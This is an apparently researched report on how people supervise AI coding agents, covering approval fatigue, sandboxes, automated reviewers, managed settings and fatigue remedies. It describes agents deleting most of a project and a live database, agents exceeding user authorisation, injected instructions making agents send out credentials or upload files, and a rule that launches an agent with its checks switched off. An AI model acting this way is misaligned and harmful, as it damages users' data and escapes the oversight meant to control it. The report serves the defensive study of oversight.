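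Even a rested user would have struggled with the 31 uninformative prompts. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in that file. In another case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. The study did not examine whether anyone had broken an employer's rule.

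### Supervision as a cause of fatigue

Fatigue may lead developers to check coding agents' work less, but checking may also cause fatigue. If it does, survey respondents who supervise heavily would also report more fatigue, even if fatigue had no effect on how well they supervised.

The best-known evidence comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI. In March 2026, BCG and the Harvard Business Review published *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, which draws on a survey of 1,488 workers at large American companies. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people whose work with AI required a lot of oversight experienced 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload, by their own account. Some described a "fog" or "buzzing" that made them step away from the computer, and others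 said they made more small mistakes.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14 percent of AI users in a survey said yes when asked whether using or overseeing AI tools too much had ever left them mentally fatigued. Respondents could only say yes by blaming AI, so the answers don't test whether AI was to blame. Because the question covered any past occurrence, the result also counts one bad afternoon the same as months of strain.

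The comparison between high and low oversight avoids that problem but has others. People with a lot of AI to oversee may have harder jobs or longer hours, and someone who is already tired may find the same amount of oversight more demanding. In its summary, BCG says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. The mistakes are also self-reported, and the published figures don't show whether tired workers approved more of the AI's output.

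Axios reports that AI can reduce this kind of fatigue when it replaces routine or repetitive tasks. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 83 percent said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of the sample said both. Agents may therefore leave people with less work, but work that is more tiring. One developer said that moving from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

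These surveys make it plausible that supervision tires people, and so does the experience of Boston nurses, who felt less fatigued after their hospital silenced its harmless alarms. If supervision is tiring, tiredness and habituation will be harder to tell apart, because each extra request adds to both. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare developers who had seen the same number of requests but had different amounts of rest.

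### The missing evidence on tired developers

No published study appears to have measured how developers' scrutiny changes with the time of day or the length of a session. Anthropic's test with planted commands came closest, since testers who had already seen many prompts missed more of the commands. But those testers had also been working for longer, and nobody tested them again after a night's sleep. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people review requests less closely as a session goes on, but leave this for others to test. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, a column on the burdens of AI-assisted programming, Gəruslu (2026) notes that few development tools yet record possible signs of strain, such as the time spent reviewing each piece of AI-generated work.

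A researcher could use the GitHub records for a first attempt at separating tiredness from habituation and time pressure. They could group each person's reviews into sittings, then compare the last reviews of an evening with the first ones the next morning, using defects found later to identify mistaken approvals. Tiredness would be the likely cause if reviewers missed more defects in the evening, while habituation or time pressure would be more likely if they missed as many in the morning.

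The comparison would not be entirely fair, because people may save easy reviews for the evening or work late only when something is urgent. The timestamps also don't show who slept well or spent the day in meetings. A company that makes a coding agent could run a cleaner test by planting the same harmless but obviously wrong request at random times, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and asking people how long they had been awake.

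Incident accounts that name tiredness as a cause are also hard to find. Grigorev lost his database late at night, but in alexeyondata he blames his reliance on the agent and on backups he had not fully tested. He had also put two projects in one setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He told Rootly that changing the older project felt natural because he knew it so well: "Wake me up at night, I'll make the change." He does not say how long he had been awake, so tiredness may still have contributed.

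## Oversight that asks less of the supervisor

An employer can improve supervision without first finding out whether its operators are tired, habituated or rushed. All three problems get worse as requests pile up, so sending operators fewer requests should help with each, much as silencing harmless alarms seems to have helped the nurses in Boston. If operators have stopped checking because they trust the system, sending them fewer requests at least brings the policy closer to what they already do.

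Decisions that people no longer make have to be settled some other way. A designer can make dangerous actions impossible for the agent, write rules in advance, or have a second model judge each action. All of these methods produce errors, so they should be judged by whether they produce fewer than an overloaded human would.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

It may seem safest to send every doubtful action to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out what would happen if people became less reliable with each review. In the model, a coding agent proposes actions, and an automated guard scores the risk of each one from 0 to 100. The guard allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the rest to a human. The human's reliability, r, is the chance that they stop a dangerous action:

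r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of the current review, and C is the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, they catch every dangerous action through the 25th review. At the 40th, their reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 15 = 0.70. From the 65th onwards, it stays at 0.2.

Dangerous actions can get through because the guard allows them or because a worn-out reviewer approves them. Lowering the threshold for escalation reduces the first failure but increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, most chosen to be hard to judge, and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

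| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, it is best to escalate 80 of the 125 actions (64 percent). Reviewing only those 80, instead of all 125, reduces the number of reviews done at the lowest reliability from 61 to 16.

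Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it in people, and the main result follows almost directly from that assumption. In this model, a fresh reviewer never misses anything, so if reviewers never got worse, the best policy would be to escalate everything.

In Anthropic's test, paid testers caught about 17 percent of planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, according to the company's August figures. This fits the idea that reliability falls with the number of reviews, but it starts near 17 percent instead of 100. With reviewers like these, safety would depend almost entirely on the guard, no matter how few actions it escalated.

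The percentages also depend on what counts as dangerous, and Turan was the only person who labelled the actions. When three language models played reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately about the same actions (a kappa score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Turan therefore stands by the general finding that more escalation makes oversight worse past some point, but not by the exact figures.

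### Deferral that accounts for fatigue

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on learning to defer, a general method for dividing decisions between an AI and a person. A deferral system chooses who should answer each case, usually giving the person the cases where the AI is least certain. Most of these systems treat human accuracy as fixed, but *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets it change with the number of cases the person has already handled.

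In their model, people improve at first as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve towards a floor. One simulated expert starts at 80 percent accuracy, peaks at 95 percent and falls towards 50 percent. The system decides whether to hand over each case based on the case itself and how many cases the expert has already handled. It has to plan ahead because, after the warm-up, each case it hands over makes the expert slightly less accurate on later ones.

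The system learns which cases to give the expert by trial and error over many simulated sessions. It earns a reward for each correct answer and a penalty if the expert's share of the work leaves a set range. It gives the expert a hard case that arrives early in the session, but may keep an equally hard one that arrives late, because the expert has become more likely to get it wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four sets of images. For the same share of human work, it was more accurate than methods that treat experts' accuracy as constant, even when the experts' fatigue patterns were new to it. But the experts were simulated by a program that made mistakes at the rate set by the curve. The test is good evidence that planning for this kind of decline improves accuracy if people really do decline this way.

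Neither model can account for fatigue from sleep loss, because both count cases rather than hours awake. Zhang and colleagues reset the count at the start of each session to represent a night's rest, so an engineer called out of bed at 3 a.m. would start at zero, as if fully rested. The models also don't distinguish time-on-task fatigue from habituation, since each extra case could add to either.

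A designer could add hours of sleep to the calculation, but would then need to know how lost sleep affects checking. The sleepy students in the Berlin experiment checked more than they did during the day, so a system that took decisions away from them because of the hour would have excluded them when they were checking more. Zhang's system also has to assign every case immediately to either the AI or the expert, but an employer could often let a risky change wait until morning.

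### Putting dangerous actions out of reach

An agent that can do little damage needs approval for fewer actions. One way to limit the damage is a sandbox, a set of limits on what a program can access, enforced by the operating system. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any login keys it was able to read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

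The limits also cover any program the agent starts. This helps with uninformative requests such as "python3 setup.py", because a script inside the sandbox can't do anything the agent can't.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent. Most of the remaining prompts should concern actions that cross the sandbox boundary, so they probably deserve more attention than the average prompt did before. Anthropic gives no figure for how well people judged these prompts, so it is unknown whether they get that attention.

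A sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague some instructions to paste into Claude Code. They looked like routine setup steps, but one was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the user had supplied the instructions, checking whether the agent was following the user's wishes would not have revealed a problem. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have prevented this.

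Even with those limits, a sandboxed agent can still ruin the project inside its own folder. A Claude Code user can also approve a command to run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could happen through "a fatigued approval click". The company's agent for office workers, Claude Cowork, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and no component outside it could grant an exception. Anthropic chose this design because people without technical training can't be expected to judge commands. It later moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine so that the agent could still respond when the machine failed, but it kept code execution inside.

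Even a sealed design needs some openings, and Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Cowork upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox allowed the upload because the servers were on its approved list.

Sandboxes help least when the task requires dangerous access. Grigorev wanted his agent to create and delete resources in Amazon's cloud. A sandbox that blocked the cloud would have saved his database, but it would also have stopped the work. If he had allowed access so the work could continue, the command that destroyed the database could have gone through too. Login credentials that didn't permit deleting databases would have protected him better.

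### Standing rules

With a standing rule, a supervisor can decide a whole class of requests in advance. OpenAI (2026) describes using narrow rules for Codex internally. Some let the agent view proposed code changes and check server status without asking, while others can block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them. Allowing status checks automatically greatly helps an engineer who has approved the same harmless one 200 times, with almost no loss of oversight.

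Left to themselves, many people write much broader rules. According to Anthropic, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had a blanket rule for a language such as Python, or for every shell command. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI found a "sizable minority" of its Codex users doing the same. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks switched off.

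A developer who clicks "always allow" to get through the last hour of a long day leaves that permission in place the next morning, when she is rested and might have refused it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that such clicks only ever widen what an agent may do. None of the products had a principled way to narrow it again. Codex does, however, let a user approve a type of action for the current session only.

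Some products also accept plain-English rules in the agent's general instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that only the model's own compliance enforces these rules. The rules give no protection if the agent misunderstands them.

### A second model as the reviewer

An automated reviewer can take context into account, which a fixed rule can't. It might allow an agent to delete a folder that the user asked it to delete, but block the same command if the agent issued it unprompted.

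In Anthropic's version, the auto mode described earlier, the agent can read files without review. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, because developers can undo those edits with version control. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which works in two stages. First, a model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the same action again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

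The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removed the contents of files and web pages that the agent had read, since an attacker could hide instructions there.

Anthropic tested the reviewer in March 2026 on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, but the two stages together blocked only 0.4 percent. Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user had authorised. The first stage missed 6.6 percent of these, but the two stages together missed 17 percent.

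Even with a 0.4 percent error rate, most of the reviewer's blocks can be false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 actions overreach, the reviewer would, at these rates, stop about 8 of them along with about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistaken. A person who had to deal with all 48 blocks might soon stop taking them seriously. But the agent usually responds to a block by looking for a safer way to do the task, and sometimes asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

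In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer could treat that as consent for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

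Wang and colleagues argue that better models can't fully solve this problem. Whether an action is authorised may depend on something the user knows but never wrote down, and no model can work out a fact that is missing from its input, so they conclude that people have to stay involved. This is a good argument for asking the user about ambiguous cases, but a weaker one for asking about everything, because a user who approves requests without reading them doesn't supply the missing fact either.

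The 17 percent figure is also uncertain. With 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The set therefore excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer might be worse at catching those.

### How often automated reviewers miss

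Anthropic ran its reviewer on the same planted commands, and it blocked 89 percent of them, compared with 13.6 percent for the human testers. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The reviewer's performance did not change with session length.

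Other tests have produced very different miss rates.

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous or overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases from Anthropic's staff | Claude Code auto mode | 17% |
| 1,053 planted commands | Claude Code auto mode | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the reviewer | Claude Code auto mode | 7% |
| Synthetic cases of overreach | Codex Auto-review | 9.7% |
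| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | Claude Code auto mode | 81% |

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the outside test that produced the 81 percent figure. Many of the risky changes in that test were edits to project files, which the reviewer never examines. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. But a reviewer that misses 11 percent of clearly dangerous commands may miss far more when the user's intent is unclear.

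Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, as graded by a model. Users had chosen their own modes, so differences between users or tasks may account for part of the gap. Willison agrees that an automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he notes that 11 percent of the planted commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

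None of these tests shows how an automated reviewer compares with an exhausted person. Anthropic did not show the 52 real cases to a new set of human reviewers. It did show the planted commands to people, but it didn't measure how tired they were, so their 5 percent catch rate after 50 prompts may not reflect how exhausted people perform. A tired engineer protecting her own company's servers might catch much more than those testers did, perhaps more than the automated reviewer. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

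### Three requests in 10,000

OpenAI's Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox without asking, and a separate agent reviews requests to go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In manual mode, the user would have faced all 720 requests. Overall, OpenAI says, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

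OpenAI measured the reviewer's approval rate of about 99 percent on requests that users had already approved. If some of those users had clicked without reading, the reviewer may have agreed with their mistakes. Its 90.3 percent success at stopping synthetic cases of overreach is more informative because it doesn't use past approvals as the standard. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that people testing the system misled it, and that it can't detect harm an agent does inside the sandbox.

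With so few requests, habituation should matter less. But a developer who watches the agent all day and receives only three requests is in much the same position as the participants in Cummings's deliberately quiet drone simulation, so passive fatigue could become the main problem. She may also have lost track of what the agent is doing by the time an important request arrives.

If the sandbox and the reviewer are good enough, the supervisor doesn't have to watch the agent. She can do other work or go home, and the agent can wait for her answer. This design is safest when the agent doesn't act if she misses a request. Relying on her to notice unflagged problems would be risky. No published study has tested whether people judge three rare requests better than 720 frequent ones.

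### Settings that users can't change

A developer who is tired of permission prompts can switch to auto-approve, even if her employer forbids it. Centrally managed settings remove that option. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains how an administrator can install a settings file on every developer's computer, or have Claude Code fetch the organisation's settings when it starts. These settings take priority over the developer's own. The example file turns off bypassPermissions mode, stops the agent from reading certain secret files and makes Claude Code ignore any permission rules that users have written, including the over-broad Python rules.

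OpenAI uses similar controls on its own staff. Employees must run Codex inside a sandbox, so they can't use full access mode. The agent can connect to approved sites but not blocked ones, and it needs approval for unfamiliar ones. According to OpenAI's documentation, customers' administrators can similarly restrict which approval settings people may choose.

These controls deal with one form of unsanctioned delegation without anyone having to know its cause. An engineer can't switch off the checks at four in the morning, whether she is exhausted, habituated or confident. The controls also make the policy definite, which matters because most organisations in the industry seem to lack clear review standards.

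Administrators can still get the details wrong. If an organisation sends out two sets of managed settings, Claude Code by default takes most settings from the higher-ranked set and shows no warning that it has ignored the other. Settings entered in Anthropic's online console don't reach Claude Cowork, even though Cowork runs on Claude Code, and none of these settings govern a personal laptop.

Locking the settings also doesn't reduce the number of requests. If an employer removes auto-approve but keeps every prompt, people may approve more requests without reading them or switch to tools the employer doesn't control. Either would be harder to detect than auto-approve, which leaves a trace in a settings file. It makes more sense to remove the bypass and reduce the number of prompts at the same time. According to Anthropic, Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, adopted auto mode because the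 prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks altogether. When the employer makes that choice, the delegation is sanctioned, and someone has at least had the chance to consider the risks before operators are tired or short of time.

### When people write their own rules

Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them stricter. Yan's experiment with a simulated day of 18 actions compared three ways of controlling the assistant. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the user's instructions. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

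Yan analysed results from 113 people.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

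The rules cut prompts by about 40 percent, but people who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (plausible range 8 to 32) than those who approved each action, after adjustment for differences in the actions and their order. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the gap was similar among those assigned at random. Writing rules didn't reliably save time either.

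The main reason is that the rules seldom allowed or blocked an action without asking the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were asked about most of the overreaching actions, and they approved two-thirds of those. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

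In most categories, "ask" was a sensible choice. For example, the assistant needed to pay for a ride to the airport that the user had requested, but it also tried to buy a lounge pass that the user had not. A single rule for spending could not allow the first and block the second. But the task never required the assistant to read private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked every overreaching action in that category without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule, as they didn't know what requests were coming.

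It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more of the requests they saw. Part of the reason is that anyone who chose "never" had already removed some requests they would probably have refused. But this can't explain the whole result, since the group blocked less overreach even when requests blocked by "never" rules are counted. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

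Participants often didn't act as they had said they would. Before the simulated day, they had said how they would want the assistant to handle some of the same actions. In the rules group, 56 of the overreaching requests were for actions that the person had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

The automated review results count against the idea that fewer requests produce better judgement. The reviewing model escalated every overreaching action and spared people eight unnecessary prompts, but these people blocked no more overreach than those who had to approve everything. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have caught all seven overreaching actions, but Yan's participants did not, even with so few to review. They struggled to decide whether an unrequested but possibly useful action was acceptable, and a lighter load doesn't make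 that easier.

Nobody in the experiment was exhausted, as the session took only about 11 minutes, including around two spent on decisions and rules. The results therefore don't show whether rules would help someone at the end of a night shift who would otherwise face a hundred more prompts, rather than the eighteen in the experiment. Yan expects the time saved to grow with longer use.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests letting the assistant go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. This would remove a click, but it would also let the assistant decide whenever the user failed to respond, as Wohleber's bored students increasingly did.

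An "ask" rule gives a tired person little protection because it returns the decision to them when they may be least able to make it well. A "never" rule applies whatever state they are in, and Yan's participants wrote 16 such rules.

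## Oversight that keeps the supervisor fit to judge

Rules, sandboxes and automated reviewers still leave some decisions to a person, and in a service that runs all night, some of them will come at four in the morning. An employer can try to make sure the person is rested, or can design the request so that even a tired person is likely to examine it. Researchers have tested shorter shifts and naps on sleep-deprived people, but they have tested redesigned requests mostly on rested people.

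### Shorter shifts

Duty limits are the most direct remedy for sleep-loss fatigue. Hospitals have tested them in randomised trials because trainee doctors have traditionally worked for 24 hours or more at a stretch. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) describes one such trial in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, three interns (first-year trainee doctors) took turns staying overnight and could be on duty for up to 34 hours. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, and shifts lasted no more than about 16 hours. Each intern worked the traditional schedule in one unit and the new schedule in the other, with the pairing chosen at random.

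Physicians followed the interns day and night and recorded suspected mistakes, which two other physicians judged without knowing which schedule the intern was on. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one. Serious diagnostic errors fell the most, from 18.6 to 3.3, but those rates are based on only 24 and 3 errors. The interns also slept nearly an hour more per day and had fewer lapses of attention.

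Landrigan and colleagues describe some mistakes in which an intern omitted a check. One intern didn't examine a patient's back and missed a rash that pointed to Lyme disease. Another left laboratory results unread for 36 hours. A tired supervisor of an AI system might omit similar checks, but Landrigan and colleagues don't report which schedule the two interns worked. The trial also didn't test reliance on automated advice and was too small to show whether shorter shifts reduced harm to patients. The interns' colleagues intercepted just over half of the serious errors made on the traditional schedule, a safeguard that an engineer working alone at night doesn't have.

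A larger trial got the opposite result. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports on ROSTERS, a trial in six American children's intensive care units. Each unit used each schedule for eight months, in random order. Doctors made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule without long shifts and 79.0 on the schedule with them. After adjustment for differences between units and periods, the error rate was 53 percent higher on the schedule without long shifts.

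Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors slept almost four hours more per week on the shorter shifts and did better on tests of alertness. But they also had more patients, an average of 8.8 each compared with 6.7.

The Boston trial had avoided this problem by adding a fourth intern. Three interns scheduled for about 79 hours a week provide 237 hours of cover, and four scheduled for about 62 hours provide 248. If only three interns had worked the shorter schedule, they would have provided 186 hours, and each would have had about 27 percent more patients at a time.

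The evidence suggests that workload caused the extra errors in ROSTERS. Errors rose at the three units where doctors already had the most patients, and fell at the unit where they had the fewest. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for patients per doctor, the shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46 percent. However, the result depended on how they adjusted. Sorting workload into four levels gave a 26 percent reduction, and sorting it into three gave a 32 percent increase. They call the workload finding exploratory. More frequent handovers between doctors are a less likely cause, since handovers increased at all six units but errors rose at only three.

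Other trials have found little effect. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, French guidance on intensive care staffing, cites one that compared 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules and found no difference in adverse events. The panel suggests no more than four night shifts a month, but this limit is based on expert opinion and is meant to prevent burnout and depression.

The two Landrigan trials give employers a good reason to limit hours and workload together. Suppose coding agents send 600 requests over 24 hours, and two engineers cover them in alternating 12-hour shifts, each handling 25 requests an hour. If the employer cuts the shifts to eight hours without hiring a third engineer, the two have to handle the same requests in 16 hours, at 37.5 an hour. They are better rested but have a third less time for each request. The new rest rules for American air traffic controllers could have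 a similar effect in an understaffed tower.

### Naps and breaks

Airlines can let pilots sleep during a flight across the Pacific. Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues (1994), in *Crew factors in flight operations 9*, tested this for NASA with 21 pilots who flew in crews of three. Twelve pilots had a planned 40-minute rest during the quiet middle part of each flight, one at a time, while their two colleagues flew the plane. The other nine kept working. The pilots in the rest group slept during 93 percent of their rest periods, for an average of about 26 minutes.

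On reaction tests during the flights, the nine pilots without naps had 124 lapses of more than half a second, or about 14 each, while the twelve with naps had 81, or about 7 each. Rosekind and colleagues also counted brief signs of sleepiness in the pilots' brain waves and eye movements from an hour before the descent until landing, and found 120 in the group without naps and 34 in the group with them.

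Four of the nine pilots in the no-nap group fell asleep anyway, although the researchers had told them to carry on as usual and two researchers were on the flight deck. The planned naps made no difference to how alert the pilots said they felt. An employer therefore shouldn't wait for operators to say they need a rest. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) describes a study with a similar result, in which people limited to four or six hours in bed soon stopped reporting much extra sleepiness even as their performance kept getting worse.

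NASA's procedure also allowed for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows sleep. Each rest ended at least an hour before the descent, and the pilot had 20 minutes to recover and a full briefing before returning to work. An engineer who supervises AI agents would need the same recovery time and briefing, along with a colleague to take over while she rests. If she works alone, she can nap only if the agents can safely be paused until she returns to work.

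*The Effects of Napping on Night Shift Performance* (Della Rocco, Comperatore and colleagues, 2000) compared naps of different lengths. Sixty air traffic controllers worked three early morning shifts in a laboratory, then came back eight hours later for a night shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. During the night, one group could sleep for two hours, another for 45 minutes, and the third not at all. All three groups took a half-hour vigilance test three times.

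| Correct responses on the vigilance test | Before the nap or break | After it | End of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nap | 125.8 | 109.1 | 96.5 |
| 45-minute nap | 118.7 | 118.1 | 109.7 |
| Two-hour nap | 125.1 | 123.4 | 115.7 |

Controllers without a nap got 23 percent fewer correct responses by the end of the night, while both nap groups declined by about 8 percent. Della Rocco and colleagues conclude that the longer nap worked better. On this measure, though, the short-nap group already scored lower before anyone slept, and it declined no more than the long-nap group. False responses give better support for the longer nap. They rose from 2.2 to 3.4 with the long nap, from 3.0 to 5.6 with the short nap, and from 1.5 to 9.0 with no nap.

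The group without a nap also had a long break, from 1:30 to 3:45 a.m., when its members could read, watch television or talk, but they still did worse afterwards. A break may be enough for time-on-task fatigue, as it was in Mackworth's clock experiment, but a controller at the end of a backward-rotating week needs sleep.

Naps made much less difference in a busier task, simulated air traffic control. They had no effect on errors, and the only clear difference in delays came at the end of the shift and favoured the short nap. Performance on this task also barely fell at the body's low point, so the test may have been too insensitive to show a benefit. Alternatively, the demanding work may have kept the controllers alert. If so, a nap would help an engineer watching a silent agent more than one tracing a fault.

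Even a short, poor-quality nap can improve alertness. *Scheduled napping on the night shift* (Signal, 2002) reports that air traffic controllers in New Zealand who were given 40 minutes to nap slept poorly, and for only 18 minutes on average, but had faster reactions and fewer signs of sleepiness at the end of the shift. Hilditch (2020) reports that an overwhelming majority of nap studies found a clear benefit for alertness and performance.

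Naps don't make up for a week of short nights. The NASA pilots who napped built up as much sleep debt as the others, about nine hours on average by the ninth day of the trip. Caffeine has similar limits. Kayser and colleagues describe an experiment in which repeated doses improved performance during 77 hours without sleep but did not restore it to normal, and the benefit disappeared after the first night.

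These experiments measured alertness, vigilance and simulated control, so they don't show whether a nap makes people check automation more. The sleepy Berlin students checked it more without napping. A nap may mainly help a supervisor notice a failure that nobody has pointed out, like the red warning lights that people missed at 5 a.m.

### Test items hidden in the work

Airport X-ray screeners look through thousands of harmless bags, and most will never see a real bomb. To keep them searching, airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fake.

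Planted items could give people who rarely see a real threat a reason to expect one, and could show how often they miss one. A company could also plant requests that an agent's user ought to refuse, provided the software ensures that approving one has no effect.

The measurements would be rough for any one person. If an engineer refuses 18 of 20 planted requests over a month of night shifts, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. A manager would learn little about her from a single night. But the company could pool a team's results to find out whether people miss more planted requests late in a shift.

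If the planted requests all look alike, operators may learn to recognise the tests and keep missing real dangers. Planted requests also add to the operator's work, although one in every hundred would add very little. No study appears to have compared tired screeners working with and without false threats, although some of the screeners who see them are bound to be tired because they work shifts. A screener who can barely stay awake may miss the planted weapon as well as a real one.

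### Asking for a judgement first

A prompt can also make it harder to accept a recommendation unread. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people making decisions with an AI's help. In one, people decided for themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. In another, they had to wait for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong recommendations compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away.

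The drawback was the effort required. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard. The experiment did not test tired people, but there is reason to worry about them because Hockey's model predicts that they will look for the least effortful way to finish. If an engineer has to write down what a command will delete before she can approve it, she may think about the answer when she is rested but type anything when she is tired at 4 a.m.

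The method therefore suits rare and serious decisions better than routine ones. If each judgement takes 20 seconds, 200 requests would add more than an hour to the day, while three would add a minute. With this method, Grigorev would have had to list what he expected to lose before his agent ran its destroy command. He would probably have named the duplicates, and the software could then have shown him that the command covered the live database.

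### Prompts that explain the consequence

Even a careful reviewer can't judge a request if the approval prompt leaves out relevant facts. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the full invoices. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt that states the consequence of approving the request just above the approval buttons, repeats the user's original instruction, and links to the steps that led to the request.

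In a test reported in November 2026, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Twenty volunteers used each of four prompts, and the last two prompts contained the same facts.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
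| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Details, instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

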